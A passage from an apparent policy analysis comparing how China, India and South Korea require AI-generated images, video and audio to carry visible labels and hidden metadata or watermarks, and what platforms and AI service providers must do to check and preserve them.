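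China's rule on exported files follows the same reasoning, but China and South Korea differ on labelling before export. If a picture shown within a Chinese service could confuse the public, it must have a text label on the image itself. The Korean guidelines give companies more freedom to put the notice elsewhere in the service.

### One phone video under each rule

For example, a 40-second video might show a presenter's AI avatar reading the weather forecast, with the presenter's consent. The avatar is lifelike, so the video needs a visible label in all three countries. The video is in the usual upright phone format, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high.

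The minimum height is 5 per cent of the 1,080-pixel short side, or 54 pixels. Chinese characters are roughly square, so the eight-character phrase at that height is 432 pixels long. It covers 23,328 pixels, or about 1.1 per cent of the frame. The shorter "AI生成" covers about 0.4 per cent.

India's withdrawn draft would have required the notice to cover a tenth of the frame's 2,073,600 pixels, or 207,360. The notice could have been a band 192 pixels high across the full width, or a square in one corner with sides of 456 pixels. Either would have had almost nine times the area of the longer Chinese label.

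| Rule | Size of the label | Time on screen |
|---|---|---|
| China, in force | Lettering at least 54 pixels high | At least 2 seconds, at the start |
| India, draft of October 2025 (withdrawn) | At least 207,360 pixels | Not stated |
| India, in force | "Prominent" | Not stated |
| India, proposal of April 2026 | "Clearly visible" | All 40 seconds |
| South Korea, in force | Perceptible to the service's users | No figure in the decree |

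How easy a label is to read depends on the screen as well as on the label's height in pixels. On a phone with a display 7 centimetres wide, the Chinese minimum gives characters 3.5 millimetres tall in a vertical video that fills the width. For a horizontal video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the minimum is still 54 pixels, but when the phone is held upright the picture shrinks to fit the width, and the characters are then about 2 millimetres tall. Both labels comply, although the second is much harder to read.

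The label's position also causes problems. In the standard's sample, it sits in the bottom right-hand corner of the opening picture, where short-video apps often put captions and buttons that can cover it. Cropping 54 rows of pixels, less than 3 per cent of the height, removes lettering at the very bottom of the upright frame.

A percentage requirement works worst for audio. The Indian draft tied the notice to the first tenth of a recording, which is six minutes for a 60-minute recording. If the notice had to fill that time, the company would have had to repeat a four-second announcement 90 times before the programme began. If the notice only had to come somewhere in the first tenth, a listener could have heard more than five minutes of a cloned voice before learning what it was. For a five-second voice message, the first tenth is half a second, too short to say "AI-generated". The present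 rule avoids these problems by requiring a notice at the start, whatever the length of the recording.

### Fixed sizes and open standards

A fixed size is easy to apply. A designer can build a 54-pixel label into a video tool without asking a lawyer, and an inspector who finds 30-pixel lettering on the same frame can call it too small without argument. Software can do much of this checking, which helps a regulator that deals with millions of files. Small companies probably gain the most, since they can least afford legal advice on what "adequately perceivable" means.

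A company can meet a fixed size and still produce a poor label, for example by putting the smallest lettering allowed on a busy background and showing it for only the required two seconds. Two seconds is a fifth of a ten-second clip, and the label reappears each time the clip loops, but it is only a third of one per cent of a ten-minute video. Anyone who skips the opening or sees only an excerpt from the middle misses the label. China partly guards against poor labels by setting general requirements alongside its figures. The measures call for a prominent sign, and the standard calls for one that users can clearly perceive. Neither requires the label to appear again in a long video.

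China's fixed rules require a written label on videos, so a blind person listening to a video gets no notice from it. South Korea instructs companies to consider users' physical abilities, which could lead a company to add a spoken label.

An open standard can handle cases like these, and it avoids ruining a film or an artwork with a large banner. But a company finds out whether it judged correctly only when somebody challenges the label. In India, a platform that gets it wrong can lose its safe harbour. Nishith Desai Associates expect platforms that are unsure of their liability to label too much content, until users stop paying attention. Their concern is about which items platforms label, but the same caution could lead platforms to make each label larger than necessary. Researchers have separately tested whether viewers change their minds about a video after seeing a label.

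A low minimum size combined with a general test seems better than either alone. The minimum rules out labels that are clearly too small, and the general test catches those that are large enough but unreadable. The main problem with the Indian draft was that its minimum was so high and applied to nearly everything. A minimum of 1 or 2 per cent of the area, limited to realistic pictures of people and events, would have been much harder to object to. The April proposal has the opposite weakness to China's rule, since it would keep a label on screen throughout without specifying its size.

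If India's pending clause on written advisories and guidelines comes into force, MeitY could try to bring back a minimum label size or duration through a guideline, without amending the rules again. A platform that disagreed would have to argue that the guideline went beyond the Act. Chambers reports that South Korea's science ministry planned a task force from February 2026 to review possible changes to the Korean Act and guidelines, so the Korean rules on what a label looks like may change too.

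## What must be hidden inside the file, and does it survive sharing?

Anyone can crop a visible label off a picture, so all three countries also use marks that only software can read. China specifies its hidden mark in detail, including the field names. India requires permanent metadata or an equivalent, but lets each platform design its own. South Korea accepts a hidden mark in place of a visible one on ordinary output, such as a cartoon. Metadata is the easiest kind of mark to add, but also the easiest to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it.

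### China's metadata record

Under the 2025 measures, a company must write three things into the metadata of every file it generates: that AI made the content, the company's name or code, and a number for the item. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) sets the format as one line of text with seven fields.

Suppose that a user asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street and then posts it on a social network. The generator's invented code is LANTERN01 and the network's is PLAZA07. Once the network has published the picture, the record in the file could look like this:

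```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"LANTERN01",
"ProduceID":"IMG-0042","ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"PLAZA07","PropagateID":"P-88310",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | Status of the content: 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company whose service made the item |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the item |
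| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the producer |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the item |
| PropagateID | That platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

Before the upload, LANTERN01 and IMG-0042 would also have been in the distributor's fields, because the producer fills in both pairs of fields when it first writes the record. Regulators released a separate guide to coding service providers together with the standard, according to HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* (2025).

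A file may hold only one such record. If a second network republishes the flood picture, its code replaces PLAZA07, and the file no longer shows that the first network carried it. An investigator can learn who made a picture and who distributed it last, but not the route in between. Yu Yonghe, who heads the technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), defended the one-record limit in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). He wrote that recording every platform would make tracing effective but raise the platforms' transmission, storage and processing costs.

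The record also has no field for the model, the user's request or the part of the picture that AI changed. A fully AI-generated image of a flood and a photograph of a real street with AI-generated water added both get a 1.

The basic record doesn't protect itself against tampering either. The two reserved fields are meant for this, but companies may leave them unused. The standard's example is a 40-character string that the producer calculates from the metadata with a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. The standard calls this a digital signature, but someone who alters the record can calculate a new fingerprint just as easily unless the calculation depends on a secret key. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, later issued more detailed advice. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) counts six guides from August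 of that year, including one on protecting the metadata.

Another of the six gives instructions for JPEG, PNG, GIF and three other families of image format, with sample code for inserting the record, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). The main scheme uses XMP, an established way of storing metadata in files, but alternatives put the record elsewhere in the file, so a platform's software may have to look in more than one place.

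### Why China does not require watermarks

Article 5 of the measures makes the metadata record compulsory and only encourages watermarks. The standard also allows watermarks but sets no technical requirements for them. The CAC explains, in Geopolitechs' translation, that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden marks within text are still technically difficult or could add to companies' costs. Yu adds that the industry regards watermarking as robust, but that many small and medium-sized platforms lack the skills for it. China thus requires the mark that most companies could add, although a watermark is more likely to last.

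Text is the clearest gap. An essay that a user downloads as a document has metadata, but a paragraph pasted from a chatbot into a message is not a file, so it has no metadata to hold the record. The only mark left is the visible label, if one is required, and it is only a few characters that the user can delete.

### Obtaining a file without a visible label in China

The hidden mark matters most when a user has lawfully obtained a copy without a visible label. Article 9 lets users ask for such a copy if they accept responsibility for labelling, but the exemption covers only the visible label. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that the metadata record must stay in the file. The CAC says the user must also declare the content as synthetic and add a visible label before publishing it.

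The exemption makes sense for, say, an artist who is happy to say that a picture is AI-made but does not want a notice printed across it. Companies have also found a commercial use for it. OCPL compares three services from ByteDance, a Chinese technology company. Dramart, which makes short videos, explains the legal requirements to users who choose the unmarked option. Dreamina, an image and video generator, gives unmarked files to paying customers and marked ones to everyone else. Seedance 2.0, which is for users abroad, leaves the visible mark off by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network.

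The rules require paying Dreamina customers to add a label before posting. If a customer doesn't, the file's only mark is its metadata.

### India: an identifier for the platform's system

India's Rule 3(3) requires a service to embed "permanent metadata or other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms" in lawful synthetically generated information (SGI), in addition to the visible label. The mark must include a unique identifier, and the whole duty applies "to the extent technically feasible". The rule does not define feasibility. Adding metadata to a JPEG is clearly feasible, but marking a live audio stream may not be. The platform must first judge feasibility itself, at its own risk.

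The "permanent" requirement is harder to meet. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a copy of the picture can leave it behind. NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* describes the Indian mark as staying with the content when people download it and upload it elsewhere. That is the rule's aim, but no kind of metadata can guarantee it. A watermark would come closer, and the phrase "other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms" could cover one.

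The identifier points to a computer system. The Indian law firm JSA (2026) summarises it as a code for "the computer resource used to create or modify such information". WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, objects in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that this identifies the platform but does not document what happened to the content. NDTV expects the mark to lead investigators to the AI tool behind a deepfake, which is possible if a platform chooses to give each of its tools its own code. Even then, the file would contain no editing history.

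This matters for footage that is mostly genuine. For example, a rights group might give a frightened eyewitness an AI-generated face. The result is realistic synthetic video of a person, so India's exclusions probably would not apply. The file would carry a label and a platform's code, but nothing in it would show that the voice, the street and the burning building are real. WITNESS gives the weaker example of a rights group that uses generative tools to subtitle its recordings, but India's final definition excludes faithful subtitles.

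It is also unclear whether India requires a unique identifier for each item. China requires a separate number for every item, but India's identifier only has to identify the computer resource, so a platform could arguably put the same code in many videos.

### South Korea: a hidden mark as the label itself

The hidden mark usually accompanies a visible label on realistic content in China and India, but in South Korea it can be the only mark on ordinary output.

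South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require the maker's name, the distributor's name or a content number, and it prescribes no format. A watermark alone can therefore be enough for a webtoon, whereas in China the company would need the metadata record even with a watermark.

The Korean approach spares companies work, but it depends more heavily on the mark's survival. If a saved cartoon loses its mark, the file contains no sign that AI made it. The harm is usually small, since cartoons rarely deceive anyone. But an invented news story also counts as ordinary output, and hidden marks are hardest to embed in text.

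### Content Credentials, and reading marks across borders

Content Credentials, the open C2PA standard, work differently from all three. Each tool that supports the standard can add an entry describing what it did to the file, and a cryptographic signature lets software check whether anyone has since altered the record. In the eyewitness example, the entries could show the original recording and the later replacement of the face.

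| | China | India | South Korea | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | AI status, maker, item number, last distributor | Identifier for the platform's system | Indication that AI made the output | Origin and successive edits |
| Shared format | Yes, national | No | None in the Act | Yes, international |
| Signature | Optional | Not required | Not required by the Act | Yes |
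| Editing history | No | No | Not required by the Act | Yes, if each tool records it |

Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection* uses a genuine photograph of a protest in Tehran, which somebody had put through an editing tool, to show the value of recording a file's history. If the tool had recorded the change and the original source, people could still have verified the authentic picture. Instead, people used the edit to discredit it. The article concedes that people can strip or fake provenance data, and that no provenance system can guarantee a complete record.

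A bare flag can also mislead when software relies on it alone. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, reports that in 2024 Meta applied its "Made with AI" label to genuine photographs retouched with AI tools. Photographers complained, and within about two months Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

A platform in one country may not be able to read a mark from another. China's format is public, so an Indian network could program its software to look for the field named "AIGC". But Indian law does not require this, and LANTERN01 would mean little without a list of the codes. Chinese platforms would find it harder to read Indian marks, because every Indian platform may invent its own scheme. WITNESS warns that provenance signals embedded in India may be unreadable elsewhere. In its submission on the draft rules (WITNESS, 2025), the organisation asked for tamper-evident metadata built on open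 standards, but the final rules name no standard.

IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* describes a shared metadata field called Digital Source Type, which records whether AI made an image or video. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the field. Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google use it, and C2PA has adopted it. But no global system exists for numbering individual items, so a Chinese content number is meaningful only to the company that issued it.

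A company could write the Chinese record, the IPTC field and Content Credentials into the same file, which would help foreign platforms. But when a Chinese network adds its own code to the metadata of a file that another company has already signed, software that checks the signature may report a mismatch unless the network signs the new version.

Yu lists mutual recognition of hidden marks between platforms as a task still ahead even within China. WITNESS prefers California's approach, which requires provenance data to follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body without naming a particular technology. India could adopt this approach by adding one sentence to Rule 3(3). Of all the changes WITNESS proposes, this would probably cost platforms the least, since several large ones already handle Content Credentials.

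### What survives sharing

OCPL reports that a screenshot, a change of file format, a re-export from editing software or an upload to another platform can remove all of a file's metadata. None of this requires bad intent. Someone who screenshots the flood picture to send it to a relative creates a new file with the phone's metadata instead of the generator's.

A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, so copying the pixels may copy the signal too. Strong compression can still weaken or destroy the signal, and OCPL notes that people can deliberately remove watermarks while keeping the picture looking good. Tools for removing both kinds of mark are easy to find in China and abroad.

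A visible label survives a screenshot, which destroys the metadata, but cropping can remove the label and leave the metadata intact. A file with a visible label, a metadata record and a watermark is therefore much less likely to lose all its marks by accident than a file with only one of them. The most vulnerable files are the copies without a visible label that Article 9 allows, if the company has not added a watermark.

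The official Chinese figures count the labels companies add. According to Yu, in the first four months major services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion items and supplied users with more than a billion files containing labels. Over the same period, large platforms including Douyin and Weibo put notices on more than 220 million items. Dividing the 220 million notices by the billion files does not give the share of labels that survive sharing, because people never post most of the files they download and post some of them many times. The 220 million also include items that users declared or that platforms suspected, where the metadata may have been missing altogether.

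Yu says that the mainstream Chinese services have largely complied with the labelling rules. Marking is less consistent elsewhere. Rijo writes that many model providers now embed an invisible mark in the files they create, either C2PA metadata or a watermark such as Google's SynthID. Google's advertising tools add both to the files they generate, whatever the advertiser's settings. Using both makes sense because the metadata holds more information and the watermark is harder to lose. But a forger can pick a generator that adds neither, and India's rules do not clearly require the developers of such tools to change them.

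Hidden marks are therefore useful mainly for content from people who are not trying to deceive anyone. For example, they let a platform automatically label a hobbyist's AI landscape. A missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is AI-generated, so platforms that find none have to rely on the user's declaration and on software that looks for other traces of AI.

### Bans on removing marks

Article 10 of China's measures forbids any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing a label. It also forbids supplying others with tools or services for doing so. India's Rule 3(3)(b) forbids intermediaries from enabling the modification, suppression or removal of the label, metadata or identifier. MeitY's draft (2025) contained nearly the same ban.

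The Chinese ban covers more people than the Indian one. A person in Shanghai who strips the record from a fake video to get it past a platform breaks the Chinese rule. A person in Delhi who does the same at home does not break Rule 3(3)(b), which binds only intermediaries, although other laws may apply to the video. The Indian rule requires less proof, however, because it does not mention intent. The Chinese ban requires malice, so the relative's screenshot is lawful.

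That could be a problem for services that lose metadata when they compress pictures to save bandwidth. Nishith Desai Associates read the Indian rules as potentially covering messaging and cloud storage services. A messaging company whose software discards metadata from every picture could argue that it has not "enabled" removal, and that keeping the data was not technically feasible. India's exclusion for routine compression does not settle this, because it concerns only whether an edited recording counts as SGI, and a clip that was already SGI remains SGI after compression.

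China also bans forging labels, while India's clause on removal does not mention forgery. Forgery could be as harmful as removal. An official who wanted to discredit a genuine video of police violence could add a record with the value 1, which would lead a platform to tell viewers that AI had made the video. WITNESS points out that India requires no signature or other means of checking whether someone has altered the metadata, so a platform might not notice a change that the rules prohibit. Chinese files with empty reserved fields have the same weakness.

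### The privacy objection

WITNESS's main privacy objection is that the Indian rules don't stop the government from compelling a platform to match identifiers with user accounts. The rules don't limit the personal data in a mark, and the ban on removal would prevent the platform from deleting an identifier that exposed someone. The mark on the group's video of its disguised eyewitness might lead back to the account that made it.

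The privacy risk depends on what platforms put in the identifier. If every video from a service has the same code, the code identifies only the service, and an investigator would need other evidence to find the user. If each video has its own number, the platform can look it up in its records. The rule allows both designs, and a privacy-conscious platform could choose the first.

Under an earlier Indian text, summarised by SCC Online, the label or identifier was to reveal "the creator or first originator" of a deepfake. The wording of the 2026 rule is better because it refers only to the computer resource. But a separate provision lets a platform give a complainant the identity of a user who has broken the rules on SGI. WITNESS fears that people could exploit this provision to unmask journalists and activists, and wants a court to authorise any disclosure and the platform to notify the user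 first.

Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on a government information portal, comes closest to an official reply. It says platforms disclose a user's identity where the law requires it and "in accordance with due process and legal requirements". This answers part of the concern about disclosure but does not address whether identifiers may be linked to accounts. A short statement from the ministry that the identifier must not contain or encode personal data would remove much of the objection.

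In China, the CAC says that the measures are meant to establish who generated an item, and Article 12 tells companies to share labelling information to help combat crime. The record has no field for the user's name, but the 2023 deep synthesis provisions require services to verify users' real identities, as Asia Growth Partners' *Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* notes. The authorities could therefore use the content number from the flood picture to ask the company that generated it which account had requested the picture. If the company had kept the relevant records, it could give them a name.

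## Who must label, and what must platforms check?

A metadata record helps viewers only if one company writes it and another looks for it. China therefore gives duties to the company that generates the file, the app store that lists the tool, the user who posts the result and the network that carries it. India places most duties on online platforms, especially the largest. South Korea regulates businesses that supply AI, and its labelling duty generally ends once a file leaves their tools.

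### China: duties from the generator to the network

Providers of AI generation services must add the visible label and the metadata record. In Geopolitechs' translation, the national standard's definition of a provider includes any organisation or individual offering AI generation to the public, even through a programming interface that lets another company's software use the model. The owner of a model and a start-up that builds a poster-design app on it can therefore both be providers. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home is not covered, because he offers no service to the public.

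Article 7 of the measures requires app stores, when they review an app, to ask the developer whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, to check the developer's labelling documents. This check could stop a tool that has no labels at all, but Article 7 does not list the documents or state what the store must do if they are inadequate. Tools offered only through a website do not go through this review.

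Under Article 10, users who post AI-generated content must declare it and label it with the network's labelling function, which the network must provide under Article 6.

The network must also check the file itself. Article 6, in AGORA's translation, sets out three notices, and the standard has a matching metadata value for each.

| What the network finds | What it must tell viewers | Metadata value |
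|---|---|---|
| A metadata record that clearly identifies the item as AI-generated | The item is AI-generated | 1 |
| No record, but the user declares the item as AI-generated | The item may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No record and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The network suspects that the item is AI-generated | 3 |

In all three cases the network must also fill in its own fields in the metadata record.

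The wording of the notice depends on the kind of evidence the network has, not on how likely it is that AI made the item. If a woman uploads her own AI-generated video and truthfully declares it, the network tells viewers only that it "may be" AI-generated, because her declaration is the only evidence. This caution is useful, since otherwise anyone could discredit genuine footage by uploading it and declaring it AI-generated. The treatment of visible labels is harder to defend. If a clip has "AI-generated" written across one corner but no metadata, and its uploader declares nothing, the network only has to say that it suspects the clip is AI-generated.

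Article 6 does not specify how thoroughly a network must check for traces of AI, set an accuracy target, or require the network to finish checking before the item appears. The six technical guides of August 2025 include a framework for detecting synthetic content, according to MLex, but they are only guidance.

It is also unclear how far Article 6 applies to private messages. The required notice goes beside "published content" and alerts the public, which fits a post on a public WeChat account better than a clip sent to a friend. Some professional work may follow different rules. In answers to reporters that accompany *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the document that issued the measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China says that any special labelling rules for particular activities take precedence. It mentions news publishing, film-making and artistic creation as areas where such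 rules may exist.

### India: ask, verify, label

India's detailed procedure applies only to a "significant social media intermediary". Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* gives the threshold as more than 5 million registered users in India. Under Rule 4(1A), which The Gazette of India (2026) sets out in full, such a platform must take three steps before it publishes anything:

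1. It requires the user to declare whether the item is SGI.
2. It uses appropriate technical measures to verify the answer, taking account of the item's nature, format and source.
3. If either the declaration or the check confirms that the item is SGI, it displays a clear and prominent label.

MeitY's example is a simple question, "AI-generated: Yes/No", which the platform then verifies with metadata and detection signals.

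A "yes" from the user is enough for a label, so the check mainly matters when the user answers "no". The platform must then look for a mark or other traces of AI, and its conclusion overrides the user's answer. The rule has no equivalent of the Chinese "may be" or "suspected" notices. If the platform's software flags a clip with low confidence, the platform must either label the clip as synthetic or publish it without a label.

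India's rule is also stricter than China's on timing, because platforms must check content before publication. Checking a recorded clip may take only a moment, but a platform cannot verify a live stream in advance because most of it does not exist yet. An explanation attached to the rule limits the platform's responsibility to "reasonable and proportionate" measures. This limit presumably applies to live video, though the rule gives no examples. Read literally, the rule also requires a declaration for "any information", including written posts. Text cannot be SGI, so platforms can probably leave out the question for those posts.

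Uploaders have a weaker legal duty in India than in China. Rule 4(1A) requires platforms to ask users whether an item is AI-generated, but does not directly require users to answer truthfully. Nishith Desai Associates expect platforms to make a false declaration a breach of their terms of use, so that they can remove the item or close the account.

### India: services that create or spread synthetic media

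Rule 3(3) applies to intermediaries of any size whose services may enable people to create, alter or share SGI. An intermediary that runs a face-swapping app, for example, must block the forbidden kinds of SGI and label and mark the rest. MeitY's answers also rule out an "export without metadata" button.

Every intermediary must also remind users of its terms and the consequences of breaking them at least once every three months. A service that enables SGI must add that anyone who directs its tool to make forbidden material may face punishment, and the rule names seven statutes, including the criminal code, the election law and a law against indecent depictions of women. AMCHAM India's *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), a paper from an association of more than 400 American companies, objects that platforms would struggle to track whether anonymous, logged-out and multi-device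 users had received the reminders. But the rules let a platform give notice through its privacy policy or user agreement and do not require proof that anyone has read it.

AMCHAM's argument about the size of the companies involved is more persuasive. When the ministry extended Rule 3(3) from services that help to create SGI to those that help to share it, it did not adapt the rest of the rule. For example, the hidden mark must identify the intermediary's system "used to create, generate, modify or alter" the item, but a network that only hosts the item has no such system.

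On paper, the extension also holds small networks to a stricter standard than large ones. A forum with 200,000 users does not have to ask for declarations or verify them, but Rule 3(3) requires it to ensure that "every" lawful item of SGI has a prominent label. The words "to the extent technically feasible" qualify only the hidden mark. A network a hundred times the forum's size need only take reasonable and proportionate measures to verify what users declare. The ministry surely did not intend this. AMCHAM asks the ministry to match the duties to a company's size and risk, and to protect companies that try in good faith to comply.

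AMCHAM also asks what platforms should do about SGI that was already online when the rules took effect. Rule 4(1A) applies before publication, so its wording does not require platforms to check old uploads. Rule 3(3) has no such wording, so it is less clear whether it applies to older items that services continue to share.

### South Korea: businesses that supply AI

South Korea's labelling duty depends on who supplies the AI. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), the law firm's Korean-language newsletter on the content industry, lists Naver, which makes the HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as examples of AI developers. Wrtn Technologies, which offers an AI writing service, may count as a business that uses a developer's AI to provide its own service. Both kinds of business are AI business operators. Someone who makes a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a user.

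The Act's duties do not apply to users. Chambers reports that the ministry made this explicit when it revised its transparency guidelines. Users in this sense include film companies as well as amateurs.

This approach is practical because the ministry can find and inspect companies that sell AI far more easily than it can check everyone who posts a video. It also means that ordinary users, such as a teenager sharing a joke picture, do not need legal advice.

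A social network does not become an AI business operator merely by carrying other people's files. If it offers an image generator, it has duties for what the generator produces, but not for what users upload from elsewhere. Under the Act, Naver must therefore label the output of its own AI services but need not label a deepfake that someone uploads to a Naver blog. Kakao likewise has no duty under the Act when someone forwards a deepfake on its messaging app, KakaoTalk.

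Once a file leaves the tool that made it, the Act does not stop a user from cropping out the label, and it does not require any network to look for a hidden mark or tell viewers about it. The problem is greatest for ordinary output such as a webtoon, whose hidden mark people cannot detect without software.

Labelling rules are harder to enforce against foreign companies. According to Shin & Kim, some companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative, for example if their AI services have more than a million Korean users a day. But the representative's tasks cover the safety of very large models and "high-impact" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, not the labelling of images and videos.

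Lawmakers have proposed changes. 배's *박성훈 의원, ‘엉터리 AI’ 제동... 정보통신망법 개정안 발의* (2026) describes a March 2026 bill to amend the Network Act, the main law on online services. It would make the local representatives of foreign online companies handle complaints and claims for redress, and introduce fines for failing to label AI output. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels* (2026) lists social platforms and messaging services among the businesses covered by the most relevant proposal, from 18 June. A rule on preserving labels would address the cropped watermark, but not files that were never labelled. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act* (2026) records a 27 July proposal to change the disclosure duties for generative AI.

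South Korea has given large platforms a different duty. A revised Network Act, in effect since July 2026, requires them to adopt policies on illegal and deliberately false information and to publish reports, according to Shin & Kim's *불법·허위조작정보 유통 방지를 위한 정보통신망법 시행령 국무회의 통과* (2026). A platform may therefore have to act on a deepfake because it is false. A harmless AI-generated video presented as real would be much less likely to fall under these policies, even though the Act requires the tool that made it to add a label.

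### One cloned voice, from generator to repost

Suppose a travel blogger films a train journey. With his brother's permission, he uses an online service to clone his brother's voice for the narration. He downloads the recording, combines it with his footage in an ordinary editing program, and uploads the video to a large social network. A stranger later downloads the video and posts it on another large network. Because the voice is realistic, all three countries require the recording to carry a label that people can perceive.

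| Step | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the voice | Voice service: label and metadata record | Voice service, if it is an intermediary: block forbidden uses, add a spoken notice and hidden mark | Voice service: label that people can perceive |
| Downloading it | Voice service: keep the label in the file, or log the request for an unlabelled copy | Voice service, if it is an intermediary: offer no way to remove the label or mark | Voice service: keep a perceptible label in the file |
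| Uploading the video | Blogger: declare and label. Network: check and add a notice | Network: ask, verify and label | No duty under the AI Basic Act |
| Reposting it | Stranger: declare and label. Second network: check and add a notice | Second network: ask, verify and label | No duty under the AI Basic Act |

The blogger can ask for a copy without the spoken notice only in China, and only if he labels the video himself. In India, Rule 3(3) does not apply to the voice service if it is not an intermediary, and the social network is then the first company with a labelling duty.

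The editing program may discard the metadata when the blogger exports the video. In China the first network would then rely on his declaration and tell viewers that the video may be AI-generated. It would also write its own record into the file, and the stranger's copy might still contain that record. The second network would presumably show the same notice, because the record would have the value 2, which does not clearly identify the video as AI-generated. If the stranger had made a screen recording instead, the copy would have no record.

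The stranger may believe that the brother really narrated the video. Article 10 does not mention what the uploader knows, so it is unclear whether an honest mistake would breach the duty to declare. In India, the stranger would answer "no" in good faith, and the second network would have to detect the cloned voice on its own. Software that examined only the pictures would miss it, because all the pictures are genuine.

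Sharing a post with the platform's own share button normally keeps the post and its notice together. Downloading the item separates them, because the Chinese notice goes beside the published item and not necessarily inside it. The Indian rule on large platforms likewise requires them to display a label with the item but does not specify that they must write it into the picture or sound.

In South Korea, if the blogger trims off the spoken notice, the AI Basic Act does not require anyone to restore it.

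### What platforms ask of their users

Private rules can fill part of this gap. In March 2024, YouTube announced that creators must disclose altered or synthetic content that viewers could easily mistake for a real person, place or event (YouTube, 2024). One of its examples is narration in a person's synthesised voice, so the blogger would have to disclose the clone on YouTube even in South Korea.

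YouTube's policy resembles India's definition, which came two years later, but is not identical. YouTube exempts clearly unrealistic scenes, animation, special effects and the use of AI to help with production. Its policy also covers places, so a creator must disclose that AI has altered a real city's skyline. India's rules refer only to individuals and events, so they may not cover the skyline.

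YouTube relies mainly on creators to disclose AI-generated media. In the Thai version of its announcement, it said that it might add a label itself in some cases, particularly where the content could mislead people, and would consider penalties for creators who repeatedly failed to disclose (Google, 2024). Occasional labels would not meet India's present rule, which requires large platforms to verify declarations before publication.

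Chinese platforms combined creators' declarations with their own checks when the labelling rules took effect. The digest attached to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), which itself has an "AI generated" notice, describes several companies' measures. In August 2025, Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese short-video app, told creators to declare their use of AI. If they didn't, Douyin would use technical tools to find suspected AI content and add a cautionary tag. It would also add hidden marks. Douyin had already required labels and real-name registration for virtual humans in 2023. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, gave users a three-step guide to tagging AI posts and reserved the right to tag posts itself.

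Toolmakers also changed their products. According to the same digest, Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot now displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, which helps when the pasted text has no metadata. SenseTime puts "AI-generated" tags on its digital humans and gives business partners documentation and programming interfaces for adding labels, so they don't each have to build their own method.

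Disputes in 2024 over how Meta, Instagram's owner, labelled retouched photographs show why a platform needs more than one kind of evidence. A user's declaration could help in such cases, but only if the platform asked how much of the picture AI had changed. India's suggested question allows only "yes" or "no", so a photographer who had removed a lamp post from a wedding picture would have to decide whether the change was material.

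### Platforms or model developers?

India's approach has a weakness in that it clearly requires AI developers to help people recognise the output only if their services make them intermediaries. The company that generates a video knows that AI made it, whereas a platform that receives the video without a mark has to guess. Marking the file once at the source would be cheaper and more reliable than having every network examine it again. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes the usual arrangement around the world as a bargain in which developers are fairly free to make general-purpose AI tools but must invest in measures that help people recognise the output.

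AMCHAM argues that many platforms lack the technical capacity to verify what users post and the legal expertise to judge whether it is unlawful. It also says that acting on the results of any current detection system would produce a significant number of false alarms. Its members have an interest in lighter duties for platforms, and AMCHAM does not propose moving those duties to model developers. But its objection to detection is also a good argument for marking files at the source, which would leave platforms less to detect.

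There is a good case for keeping duties on platforms as well. AMCHAM itself acknowledges that a network with tens of millions of users can spread synthetic content furthest and fastest, and has the most resources for checking it. Platforms also receive files whichever tool made them, so they might catch uploads that a duty on developers would do little to prevent, such as those made with a foreign generator that ignores Indian law or a model run on a home computer with the marking switched off.

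These arguments justify giving platforms a duty, but they don't justify exempting generators. If mainstream tools always marked their files, platforms could label most honest users' videos automatically and use detection software only for the rest, which is how China's rules work.

India could move closer to this model by building on Rule 3(3), which already contains suitable duties for generators. But MeitY's rules bind only intermediaries, so extending the duties to every generator would probably require Parliament to amend the Act. For now, a developer that wants to avoid Rule 3(3) has to argue that its tool's output is its own and not its users'. If that argument succeeds, the developer cannot claim safe harbour for the output.

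## What are companies and users liable for when a label is missing?

A missing label seldom leads directly to a fine. In India, a platform that neglects its duties can lose its best defence in court. In China, officials have to apply a penalty from another law. In South Korea, the ministry can fine a company only if the company ignores an order to add the label.

### India: losing a defence

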